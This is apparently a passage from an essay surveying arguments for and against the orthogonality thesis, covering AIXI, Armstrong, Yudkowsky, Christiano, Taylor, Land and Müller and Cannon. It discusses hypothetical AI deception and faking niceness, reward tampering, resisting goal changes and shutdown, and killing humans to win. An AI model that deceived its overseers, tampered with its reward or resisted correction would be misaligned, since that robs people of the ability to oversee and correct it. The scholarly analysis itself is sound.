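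AIXI supplies both, at least in theory. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. AIXI isn't given a model of its environment, so it assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The starting weight halves with each extra bit in the program, and AIXI then shifts weight towards the environments that fit its observations. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter claims there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

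No computer can run AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it is not even "limit computable", which means that no program is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can keep revising its answers forever. One difficulty is determining whether two actions have exactly the same value. They also proved that a version that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is limit computable. Hutter's variant, AIXI-tl, is by his definition more intelligent than any agent limited to computing time *t* and program length *l*, but it needs computing time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and 2^*l* has 302 digits if *l* is 1,000 bits.

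In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano wrote that the only robust argument for orthogonality is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal. He called even that "a bit dicey" and pointed out that it doesn't address efficiency. The article's answer is that there is no known reason why a happiness maximiser would have a practical counterpart but a paperclip maximiser would not.

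Another problem is that AIXI's final goal is always to get reward. In a 2012 draft of his paper, Armstrong wrote that AIXI and its variants work for whatever utility function one plugs into them. In the published version, he wrote "reward signal" instead and added that one can pair any measurable goal with such a signal, for example by rewarding the agent for each paperclip. But that agent's final goal would still be the reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses chess to illustrate the difference between utility and reward. An agent that maximises utility would try to reach a winning position on the board, whereas one that maximises reward would try to make its sensors report the maximum reward. So AIXI shows that extreme intelligence is compatible with one final goal, getting reward. Whoever controls the reward can get AIXI to pursue many other goals, but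 only as means to that reward.

Giving the agent its own utility function removes this limitation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how an advanced reward-seeking agent works against each attempt to stop it from tampering with its reward, and how this problem disappears when the agent evaluates outcomes with a utility function instead. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter replaced AIXI's total reward with any continuous utility function of the agent's history of actions and observations, and proved that a best policy always exists. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events in the very distant future hardly affect the utility.

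They also show that without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent scores only the first time it takes a certain action, and that taking it at step *t* scores 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at step 10 scores 0.9, acting at step 100 scores 0.99, and never acting scores 0. Acting one step later always scores higher, so no policy is best. An agent that waited until the millionth step would still score 0.999999, so an agent can pursue a goal very successfully even when there is no perfect way to do so. A more serious limit is that these utility functions depend only on what the agent does and observes, so a paperclip that leaves no trace in the agent's observations can't affect the score.

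### An unlimited designer

Armstrong tries to argue from these impossible agents to ones that could exist in our universe. He imagines a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, that has to design an AI to achieve G in our world. The being would find the most effective design that physics allows. Although the being itself could never exist, whether a design works does not depend on who thought of it. So if the being could succeed, a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible.

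Armstrong then sets out what someone who denies the thesis must accept. There must be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
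- A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so. (Armstrong treats the society itself as the algorithm here.)
- No alien society could succeed where the human ones failed.
- No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and says the one about a motivated society achieving G conflicts with everything we know about human nature. But he also says they all follow from the first, so the list doesn't give seven separate reasons to accept the thesis. Someone with good grounds for the first claim would accept the others too.

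The list also depends on what counts as having a goal. Armstrong suggests that a threat might motivate a society to pursue G, in which case its members would want G only in order to survive. He can still count that society as an agent with goal G because his informal test is less strict than Bostrom's definition of a final goal. On Armstrong's test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so something that makes ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A critic can agree that threatened people would make paperclips very efficiently and still deny that any brilliant agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

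The designer might also fail. It would find the best possible agent for achieving G, but if G handicapped every agent that held it, the best one might not be very intelligent. The thought experiment gives no independent reason to think that such goals don't exist. It is better at shifting the burden of proof, which was Armstrong's stated purpose. He wrote in his 2012 draft that the paper would succeed if people who expect a smart AI to find the right morality had to argue for that view instead of assuming it.

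### Agents that people could build

Armstrong sets aside goals that are too unwieldy to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He adds that it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent. His most unusual example is an agent that wants to prove the "Gödel statement" of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a true statement of arithmetic that a given system of reasoning cannot prove, so each increase in the agent's intelligence would give it a new statement to prove. He does allow impossible goals, such as disproving a basic law of logic.

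For the remaining goals, he argues that if people can build an AI of roughly human ability, very little limits which goals it could have. He doesn't rely here on designs whose utility function U can be replaced, since neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function.

He starts with the goals that people already have, whether they are saints, serial killers, firefighters or conceptual artists. If even one person has ever had a certain goal, he thinks people could build an AI with a similar one, most obviously by digitally copying that person's brain. They could then push the goal further, for instance by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they might take a copy of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Only this last step would take them well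 outside the range of human goals, and it assumes that someone could replace one goal with another without damaging the rest of the mind.

Armstrong's other methods combine existing algorithms. A person held at gunpoint will work hard at almost anything, from solving equations to walking dogs, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. One of the methods builds the gunman and the victim into a single AI. The victim is a capable agent that cares above all about its own survival. The gunman is a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the agent if there is too little. If the agent is anything like a human being, Armstrong expects it to adopt G as its own goal in time, as some hostages come to side with their captors. Until then it would have a motive to deceive the program, so the method depends on how accurately the program measures progress.

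Programmers could also combine two agents with different goals and have them negotiate a shared one. Armstrong thinks this would probably reduce intelligence only slightly, since committees of two can work very well. Or programmers could build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans, as vengeful people sometimes try to do. He concludes that these methods could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any goal people can understand.

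Armstrong's main argument about superintelligent AI concerns oracles, which are superintelligences that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G, so the two together would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Armstrong infers that anyone who rejects the thesis must think oracles are impossible. He finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own plans, and it would be odd for that ability to disappear whenever somebody tried to use it for a different goal.

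However, if every superintelligence cared about right and wrong, each might refuse to advise a paperclip maker, or might mislead it. Armstrong also suggests having a large committee of human-level AIs check a superintelligence's actions, but he admits this fails if the superintelligence is so far beyond human ability that it could trick or seduce any committee. His combinations are therefore most convincing for AIs of human or moderately superhuman ability.

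### A vast space can still have structure

None of these arguments rules out a proof that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Anton Geraschenko, the commenter who worried that exceptions could make the thesis trivial, complained in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016) that people can defend a version that is true but useless and then rely on one that is useful but implausible. Later in the same Arbital discussion, Geraschenko compared the argument from the size of mind space to the claim that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. In fact, every whole number above 1 has only one (12, for example, is 2 × 2 × 3), and mathematicians know this from a theorem, without checking each number. Mind space is also vast but not arbitrary, and Geraschenko expected that there could be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts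 goals.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the size of mind space to be the whole argument, and that his later arguments include mathematical models of agents that keep arbitrary goals while redesigning themselves. Geraschenko answered that models that assume unlimited computing power show only that the thesis is true of a broader space of minds than the one people care about.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that an agent with unlimited computing power can pursue any continuous utility function as well as possible, so a theorem that excluded any of those goals would have to depend on limits of time or memory. They also give an example of a goal with no best policy, but this small restriction depends on the goal's mathematical form rather than its moral worth. Maximising paperclips and maximising happy days are both continuous goals if later paperclips and later happy days count for steadily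 less. A theorem that ruled out the paperclip maximiser but allowed the happiness maximiser would have to rely on a difference in how hard the two goals are to compute, and paperclips seem easier to define than happiness.

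## Does an unusual goal make an agent less capable or less stable?

A paperclip maximiser might be possible but unable to compete with other agents that have the same resources. It might neglect everything that doesn't look like a paperclip, or lose interest in paperclips as it learned more about the world. According to the strong form of the thesis, it need not have either weakness.

### Science without curiosity

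In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky begins his argument for the strong form by imagining that aliens pay people for each paperclip they make. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem, so he argues that it could plan just as well.

One objection is that an agent that cares only about paperclips would be worse at research. A curious scientist studies electromagnetism for its own sake and ends up with electric motors, while the agent seems likely to keep examining paperclips. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this objection has already worked out that broad research leads to more paperclips. An agent that predicts at least as well as the critic would work this out too, and would do the research. For the same reason, it would pretend to be nice for as long as pretending helped. He adds that fetching milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it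 is not vastly harder than fetching it for its own sake.

The reply is less convincing for discoveries nobody could have foreseen. A curious agent follows up a strange result without first estimating how useful it will be. A paperclip maximiser could imitate this by setting aside a tenth of its time for anything surprising, if experience showed that this habit helped it make more paperclips. It would have to check occasionally that the habit still helped, which takes time, but a curious agent also wastes time on puzzles that lead nowhere. Yudkowsky claims only that instrumental goals are "almost-equally" as tractable as final ones.

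### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

An agent also has to keep its goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he expects the pill would lead him to murder people, and he judges that outcome by his current values. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could rewrite itself to care about all sapient life. It would judge this change as it judges any other action, by the number of paperclips that would result. If it expects to make a million paperclips with its present goal and a thousand with the new one, it will keep its present goal.

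In its argument for goal preservation, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) claims that an agent fixated on maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, will never choose the action. "Never" is too strong, since a paperclip maximiser would accept a new goal if accepting it led to more paperclips.

Yudkowsky argues that the reasoning that makes goals stable does not make false beliefs equally stable. An agent that is fairly sure the sky is green would expect a future self who believed it was blue to be mistaken. But it also knows that a camera would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so it has reason to check the camera and revise its belief if necessary. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to let that desire depend on a camera reading, because it would not expect doing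 so to produce more paperclips.

In the comments, Geraschenko pointed out that the Gandhi argument shows that agents will try to keep their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might protect them and still pay a penny for each swap from water to coffee, coffee to tea, and tea back to water, until it ran out of money.

An agent that redesigns itself also needs a way to be confident that the new version will share its goal. Researchers have studied this problem with mathematical models called tiling agents. Yudkowsky reported in early 2017 that the latest models could reason about themselves, keep their goals and cope with uncertainty about mathematics. But their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^*n*) steps for a statement of size *n*, the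 number of steps for a statement of size 10 has 309 digits.

All these models allow any goal, so they give us no reason to think an efficient version would suit kind goals better than making paperclips. A sceptic could doubt that anyone will make them efficient, whatever the goal, but then Gandhi's values would be as hard to preserve as the paperclip maximiser's.

### Christiano's three doubts

Christiano did not expect AI to become kind on its own, but he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high, even if the thesis only required an agent with an unusual goal to be 50% as efficient as its rivals. He was willing to call that version "very likely". He described three ways in which some goals might reduce an agent's efficiency more than others.

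Agents that only want to reproduce and expand their influence may have a basic advantage over agents with a fixed goal. Christiano pictures a powerful agent as containing many internal processes, some of which may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's overall goal, much as a department in a company may grow for the sake of growing. An agent with a fixed goal must keep suppressing these processes, while one that wants only influence might save some of that effort by letting competition change its internal character.

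Goals about the outside world may also take more resources to pursue than goals about sensory input. Some useful algorithms may work by improving their sensor readings, as a reward-seeking agent does. Making such an algorithm pursue real paperclips, rather than sensor readings of paperclips, might use a constant fraction of the agent's resources, however advanced the agent became.

Finally, complex goals take up resources. Suppose an agent devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication to its goal. It then can't take the goal into account in its smaller decisions, and Christiano doubts that generic behaviour at that level can serve every possible goal. If it can't, the agent has to spread information about its goal more widely, which takes more resources when the goal is complex. The agent could shorten the description by pointing to the goal, as in "I want whatever is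 written in the envelope over there". But a small loss remains if even the pointer is longer than a description of the simplest possible goal.

These doubts do not all apply equally to the strong form, which sets aside difficulties that come from the goal itself. Having to remember a complex goal's description is one such difficulty, because people would have to do it too if aliens paid them to pursue the goal. The other two difficulties concern an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, and hired agents could avoid them. An influence-seeking agent paid in wealth could make paperclips without suppressing its own drift, and a reward-seeking agent paid in reward could make them without any repurposing. Christiano offered the doubts as possibilities and gave more weight to the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here".

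### What a 5% handicap would cost

Yudkowsky asked whether it would matter much if an agent were only 95% as efficient as its rivals but had equally good technology. Christiano called such a loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic" and supported this with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies by luck and follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve). The standard deviation is a factor of 2, so a project one standard deviation above the typical level is twice as productive.

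The calculation takes four steps:

1. The logarithm of each project's productivity has a standard deviation of ln 2 ≈ 0.693.
2. If the two projects' luck is independent, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980.
3. A 5% handicap shifts that difference by ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051, which is −0.051 / 0.980 ≈ −0.052 standard deviations.
4. A normally distributed quantity falls below −0.052 standard deviations about 47.9% of the time, so the handicapped project wins about 48% of the time instead of 50%.

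Christiano noted that the handicap matters more if luck varies less or averages out over time. The same formula shows by how much:

| Handicap and luck | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5% handicap, luck varies by a factor of 2 | 48% |
| 5% handicap, luck varies by a factor of only 1.1 | 35% |
| 5% handicap, luck averages out over 100 independent periods | 30% |
| 50% handicap, luck varies by a factor of 2 | 24% |
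| 90% handicap, luck varies by a factor of 2 | 1% |

A handicap also matters more when there are more competitors. With ten projects, each would normally have a 10% chance, and a 5% handicap would reduce one project's chance to about 8.9%. That is a relative loss of 11%, compared with 4% for two projects.

In the model, the size of a handicap matters more than whether it is exactly zero. Christiano worried that people are bad at judging that size. He wrote that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. He therefore preferred to hold researchers to the stricter standard, under which the loss shrinks towards zero, unless meeting it proved impossible.

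### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The Gandhi argument assumes that an agent makes a mistake if it abandons its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who predict goal preservation from instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, and Southan et al. argue that means-rationality does not forbid an agent to abandon its goal.

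Suppose a machine has the goal of making a batch of paperclips, which takes two days. On Monday night it can press a button that protects this goal, and if it doesn't, it will lose the goal by Tuesday. It does all of Monday's work but doesn't press the button, and on Tuesday it does nothing. According to the timing argument, the machine never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time, because it stops working only after it has lost the goal.

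The natural reply is that there is such a moment, on Monday night. The machine still has the goal of finishing the batch, knows that the batch won't be finished unless it presses the button, and doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. But the agent's mistake is not taking the means to its goal, and it makes that mistake while it still has the goal. A novelist who badly wants to finish her book, and takes a drug that she knows will destroy that wish, acts against her own aim when she swallows it.

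Whether a machine would press the button depends on how it evaluates the future:

- If it judges all later days by the goal it has now, it presses, because pressing leads to a full batch and not pressing leads to none.
- If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it has no special reason to press. It even has a reason to adopt a goal so easy that it can't fail.
- If it considers only the present day, the question of pressing hardly arises, but a machine that never looks beyond today could not plan well enough to be very capable.

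An ordinary utility maximiser works in the first way, so it would protect its goal even if philosophers decided that rationality doesn't require it to. Southan and colleagues dispute the broader claim that any rational agent, however alien, will tend to preserve its goals. They have a point, because having a final goal doesn't by itself settle how an agent evaluates losing it. Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals.

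The timing argument barely weakens the strong form in any case. It applies to Gandhi's goal as much as to the paperclip maximiser's, so it gives no reason to think unusual goals are less stable than kind ones.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent may also give up its goal because doing so serves that goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the captive rewrites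 its goal.

Häggström adds that this may depend on the captive's theory of rational choice. The example works for the two classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems to fail for functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach on which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined what others predict it will do. Such an agent might refuse, and might therefore seldom be threatened, since a kidnapper who foresees a refusal has little to gain from a threat.

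Miller and colleagues, including Häggström, argue that an agent might change its goal even without a kidnapper. They say three conditions would usually have to hold: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

They illustrate this with an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it nicely. Alice can foresee that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. If she could see the AI rewrite its goal so that it hated breaking promises, she would trust it, and both would be better off. A reputation for honesty can also earn her trust, but only if the AI would lose more from a bad reputation than it would gain by cheating.

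Threats and bargains can work in a similar way. An AI that publicly gave itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail would be a poor target for it. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that had changed itself so that it could not bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80. If both had made that change, neither would get anything.

Even a goal of perfect honesty can leave an agent worse off. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. An AI known to be incapable of lying would announce a strong castle, so an attacker would infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If destruction means a loss of 100 and a raid means a loss of 20, this AI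 loses 50 on average, while one known to be capable of lying loses only 20.

The changes worth making therefore depend on the situation, which a more intelligent AI would presumably understand better, so Miller and colleagues say that an AI's goal would come to depend on its intelligence. The pressure to change is greatest where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Let *p* be the share of an AI's goal that it devotes to winning favourable treatment from the others, and suppose its income rises with *p*. Any AI that keeps *p* low will die, so *p* approaches 1 among the survivors. If the AIs could agree on an upper limit for *p* and enforce it, they could all keep more of their original goals.

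In that last environment, the strong form fails if stability means keeping a goal under all conditions, because a goal of winning favour and surviving would last longer than a goal of making paperclips. But a goal of making people happy would erode too. With fewer competitors, much depends on the other AIs' goals. An AI that shares their goal has little to renegotiate, so in a community of paperclip maximisers, an AI that wanted to make people happy would have to compromise. None of this makes an agent with an unusual goal worse at thinking, since each time it rewrites its goal, the change is a good move by the standard of the old one.

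### Taylor's middle position

The discussion so far has treated an agent's goal and its knowledge as separate parts. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that advanced minds divide so neatly. She takes the strong form to imply that an agent's program is as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal, give or take a constant. She rejects both this and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. In her view, growing intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same.

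One of her arguments concerns an agent's ontology, the set of things it believes to exist. People usually state goals in terms of an ontology, and learning more can overturn it. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then finds out that there is no heaven. Paperclips exist, but Taylor thinks they become a less natural category for a mind that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new ontology. If there isn't one, an agent's goal will partly depend on how much the agent understands.

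The hired workers would face much of this difficulty too, since they would have to decide whether an odd piece of bent wire counts as a paperclip. But they could ask the aliens, while a paperclip maximiser has nobody to ask. It could consult any definition its designers gave it, but there may be no right answer in cases the definition doesn't cover. It would have to decide those cases somehow, and a more intelligent version might decide them differently. This is a real problem for the claim that goals stay exactly fixed. It is a weaker reason to expect the agent to be less capable, because it can make paperclips very efficiently while a few borderline cases remain undecided.

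Taylor also argues that, because real computers are limited, simple agents can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so their preferences will be inconsistent. Very intelligent agents will tend to remove inconsistencies, because others could exploit them through a series of bad trades. So some kinds of goal are more natural at some levels of intelligence than at others. But consistency does little to restrict what an agent values, since a paperclip maximiser can be consistent as easily as a happiness maximiser can.

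Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose a watermill would make 300 paperclips in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a windmill would make 200 in a dry year and none in a wet one. One agent thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and values every paperclip the same. It scores the watermill 150 and the windmill 100, so it builds the watermill. A second agent thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one but values wet-year paperclips half as much. Its scores are 100 and about 67, which have the same ratio, so it also builds the watermill. Nobody could tell from such choices which agent has which beliefs. Since beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, Taylor thinks it unlikely that values are completely independent of it.

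She applies this argument to Yudkowsky's aliens. He asks people to imagine wanting paperclips by giving them the strange belief that aliens will pay for paperclips. But more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens will reward and what they will accept as a paperclip, so the behaviour meant to represent a fixed goal would change as they learned.

Her main model of a mind with limited resources is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so nothing forces their probabilities to a particular value, but the market keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities. If the market also handled statements about how valuable various outcomes are, it would revise those probabilities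 too. The agent's goal would then change over time without converging on one that all such agents share.

These arguments make it doubtful that minds in general have a separate, unchanging goal. The strong form requires only that, for each goal, some efficient design keeps the goal separate from what the agent learns. Taylor replies that simple attempts at such designs have a bad record. A system that searches through a huge number of programs may find one that is a better agent than the system itself and that takes over with goals of its own. Nobody has either shown that every design must fail this way or built an efficient one that doesn't. Taylor guesses that goals and intelligence are three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but adds that it is unclear what question she is answering.

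*Orthogonality is expensive* makes a related complaint, that generality is too inefficient. A system that must be ready for any goal can't take full advantage of patterns that matter only to some goals, so real designs will trade some generality for efficiency. This is an objection to a single machine that could serve every goal equally well, but not to the strong form, which allows a different specialised machine for each goal.

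### Land and the goal of more intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Taylor. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that the only real purposes are the means that almost every goal requires, such as self-preservation, efficiency and resources. These are often called Omohundro drives, after Steve Omohundro, who described them in 2008. As evidence, Land says that every final goal found in nature began as a means to something else and then grew out of proportion.

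Pollack finds this plausible as an account of evolution, since love, loyalty and justice may have arisen because they helped people's ancestors pass on their genes. But he regards Land's further claim, that nobody has the slightest prospect of finding purposes outside nature, as a statement of faith. Pollack also argues that if there are no such purposes, people are free to choose whatever goals they like.

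Land's evidence also supports the opposing view. A taste for sugar may have begun as a means of getting enough energy, but people now want sweet things for their own sake, even when sugar harms them. If evolution repeatedly turns means into ends that persist after they stop being useful, intelligent creatures can have final goals other than survival and power.

Land also rewrote the Gandhi example. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land holds that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence, and that anyone who defends the refusal by reasoning relies on the intelligence they refuse to trust. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or study the pill first. Suppose a paperclip maximiser were offered a pill that would multiply its output by ten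 but had a 50% chance of erasing its goal. It would take the pill, because it would expect to make five times as many paperclips on average. An ambitious agent may therefore risk its goal rationally, whatever the goal is.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into an argument about competition. A paperclip maximiser must keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after it learns that the goal was an accident of training, and turn down improvements that would weaken the goal. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid these problems. The essay grants that an agent can do science without valuing science, but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives last through repeated changes to itself.

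However, a sensible paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips until its rivals were no longer a danger, and until then spend its resources much as they did. Protecting its goal would still take some effort, but perhaps very little. Competition also may not always favour intelligence. One commenter on the essay said that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans to control the future.

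The author takes more seriously the possibility that an agent with a pointless goal might win early and suppress all competition. The author replies that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. These needs do give the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but not to stop wanting paperclips. The author also lists findings that would count against the essay's view, including AI models that keep the exact targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world, and agents with rigid, narrow goals that routinely beat intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments.

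## Does being intelligent include judging one's own goals?

The arguments for the thesis rely on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A critic may reply that the thesis is true only because of this definition. If intelligence also includes asking whether one's goals are worth having, a brilliant machine devoted to making paperclips might be impossible.

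### Thin and thick rationality

Economists use a thin conception of rationality, on which someone devoted to counting blades of grass may be perfectly rational. On a thick conception, some things are not worth wanting, and a rational agent would not want them. Bostrom writes about "intelligence" instead of "rationality" partly to avoid this dispute.

Bostrom illustrates the difference between being intelligent and being fully rational with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no reason for this attitude, and Parfit argues that it is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent.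 The man might predict and plan superbly while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational agent would have.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), an earlier post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this reply a "dubious definitional game". The author suspects that if Parfit's example works, it is because anyone very skilled at planning couldn't keep up such an attitude. It might clash, for example, with the man's other desires or with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday.

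This is partly right. Suppose the man has a dental appointment on Wednesday, with an anaesthetic. On Monday he would pay £1 to move it to Tuesday without one, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. On Tuesday morning he does care about the pain, so he pays £50 to move the appointment back. He has spent £51 and has the appointment he started with. A good planner would foresee the second payment and keep the £1, or would book a Tuesday appointment that he could not cancel. So the man can be a good planner, but he has to allow for his change of preference on Tuesday or prevent himself from acting on it.

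A paperclip maximiser does not have this problem, because it wants the same thing every day. Even a machine that never cared, on any day, about paperclips made on Tuesdays could plan consistently, perhaps by doing its repairs on Tuesdays and making paperclips the rest of the week. Anyone who calls this machine irrational must mean that its preference is arbitrary, which criticises its goal rather than its planning. So even if Parfit's man plans poorly, it does not follow that the paperclip maximiser does.

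### Would another word make a difference?

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues that defining intelligence to require reasonable goals would not change what a paperclip maximiser does or how powerful it is. If a machine can enclose a star to capture its energy, people have the same reason to worry about its goals whether or not they call it intelligent.

Armstrong would have preferred a different word, such as "efficiency". He points out that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, whereas making the same claim about "superefficient algorithms" for a given task sounds ridiculous. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The change of wording shows how much the word "rational" influences people's intuitions, though "algorithm" may also influence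 them by suggesting something simple and mechanical.

These replies answer an objection that is only about words. They do not show that a machine could become able to remake the world without also becoming able to criticise its own goals. If the two abilities always develop together, such a machine is impossible, whatever we call it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a version of this more serious objection.

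### Müller and Cannon's argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for believing that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

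They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but at a higher level. People would lose control of a superintelligence because it would outdo them at almost everything. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on that goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

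One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so any agent with general intelligence also has the instrumental kind. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part, and that the rest of the agent's intelligence might still rule out some goals.

They therefore try to use one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the second becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals, including on moral grounds, and can change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeded ours should be able to do the same. To deny that it would abandon a bad goal, they say, one would have to claim one of four things about intelligent agents:

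- They are unable to reflect on their goals.
- They are able to, but would not do so.
- They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
- They would reflect on their goals and revise them, but still not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any human, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that more computing power could help it win more often. Müller and Cannon think this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem belongs to general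 intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's main example is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and to conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant to its situation would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals.

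They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to make AI an existential risk and narrow enough to exclude moral reflection. They still think that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do great damage and perhaps cause a catastrophe.

### Häggström's answers

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He also goes through the four options and rules out two. A superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it would surpass humans in almost every domain of interest, including ethical reasoning. It also could not revise its goal and then fail to act on the new one, since an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. The remaining options are that it could reflect on its goals but does not, or that it reflects but does not revise them.

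A superintelligence would think constantly about its instrumental goals, because choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. Häggström is unsure whether it would also think about its final goal. People seem to benefit from sometimes looking at their lives from outside, and they do so more than other animals. A superintelligence might do so even more, but he thinks this could depend on its design.

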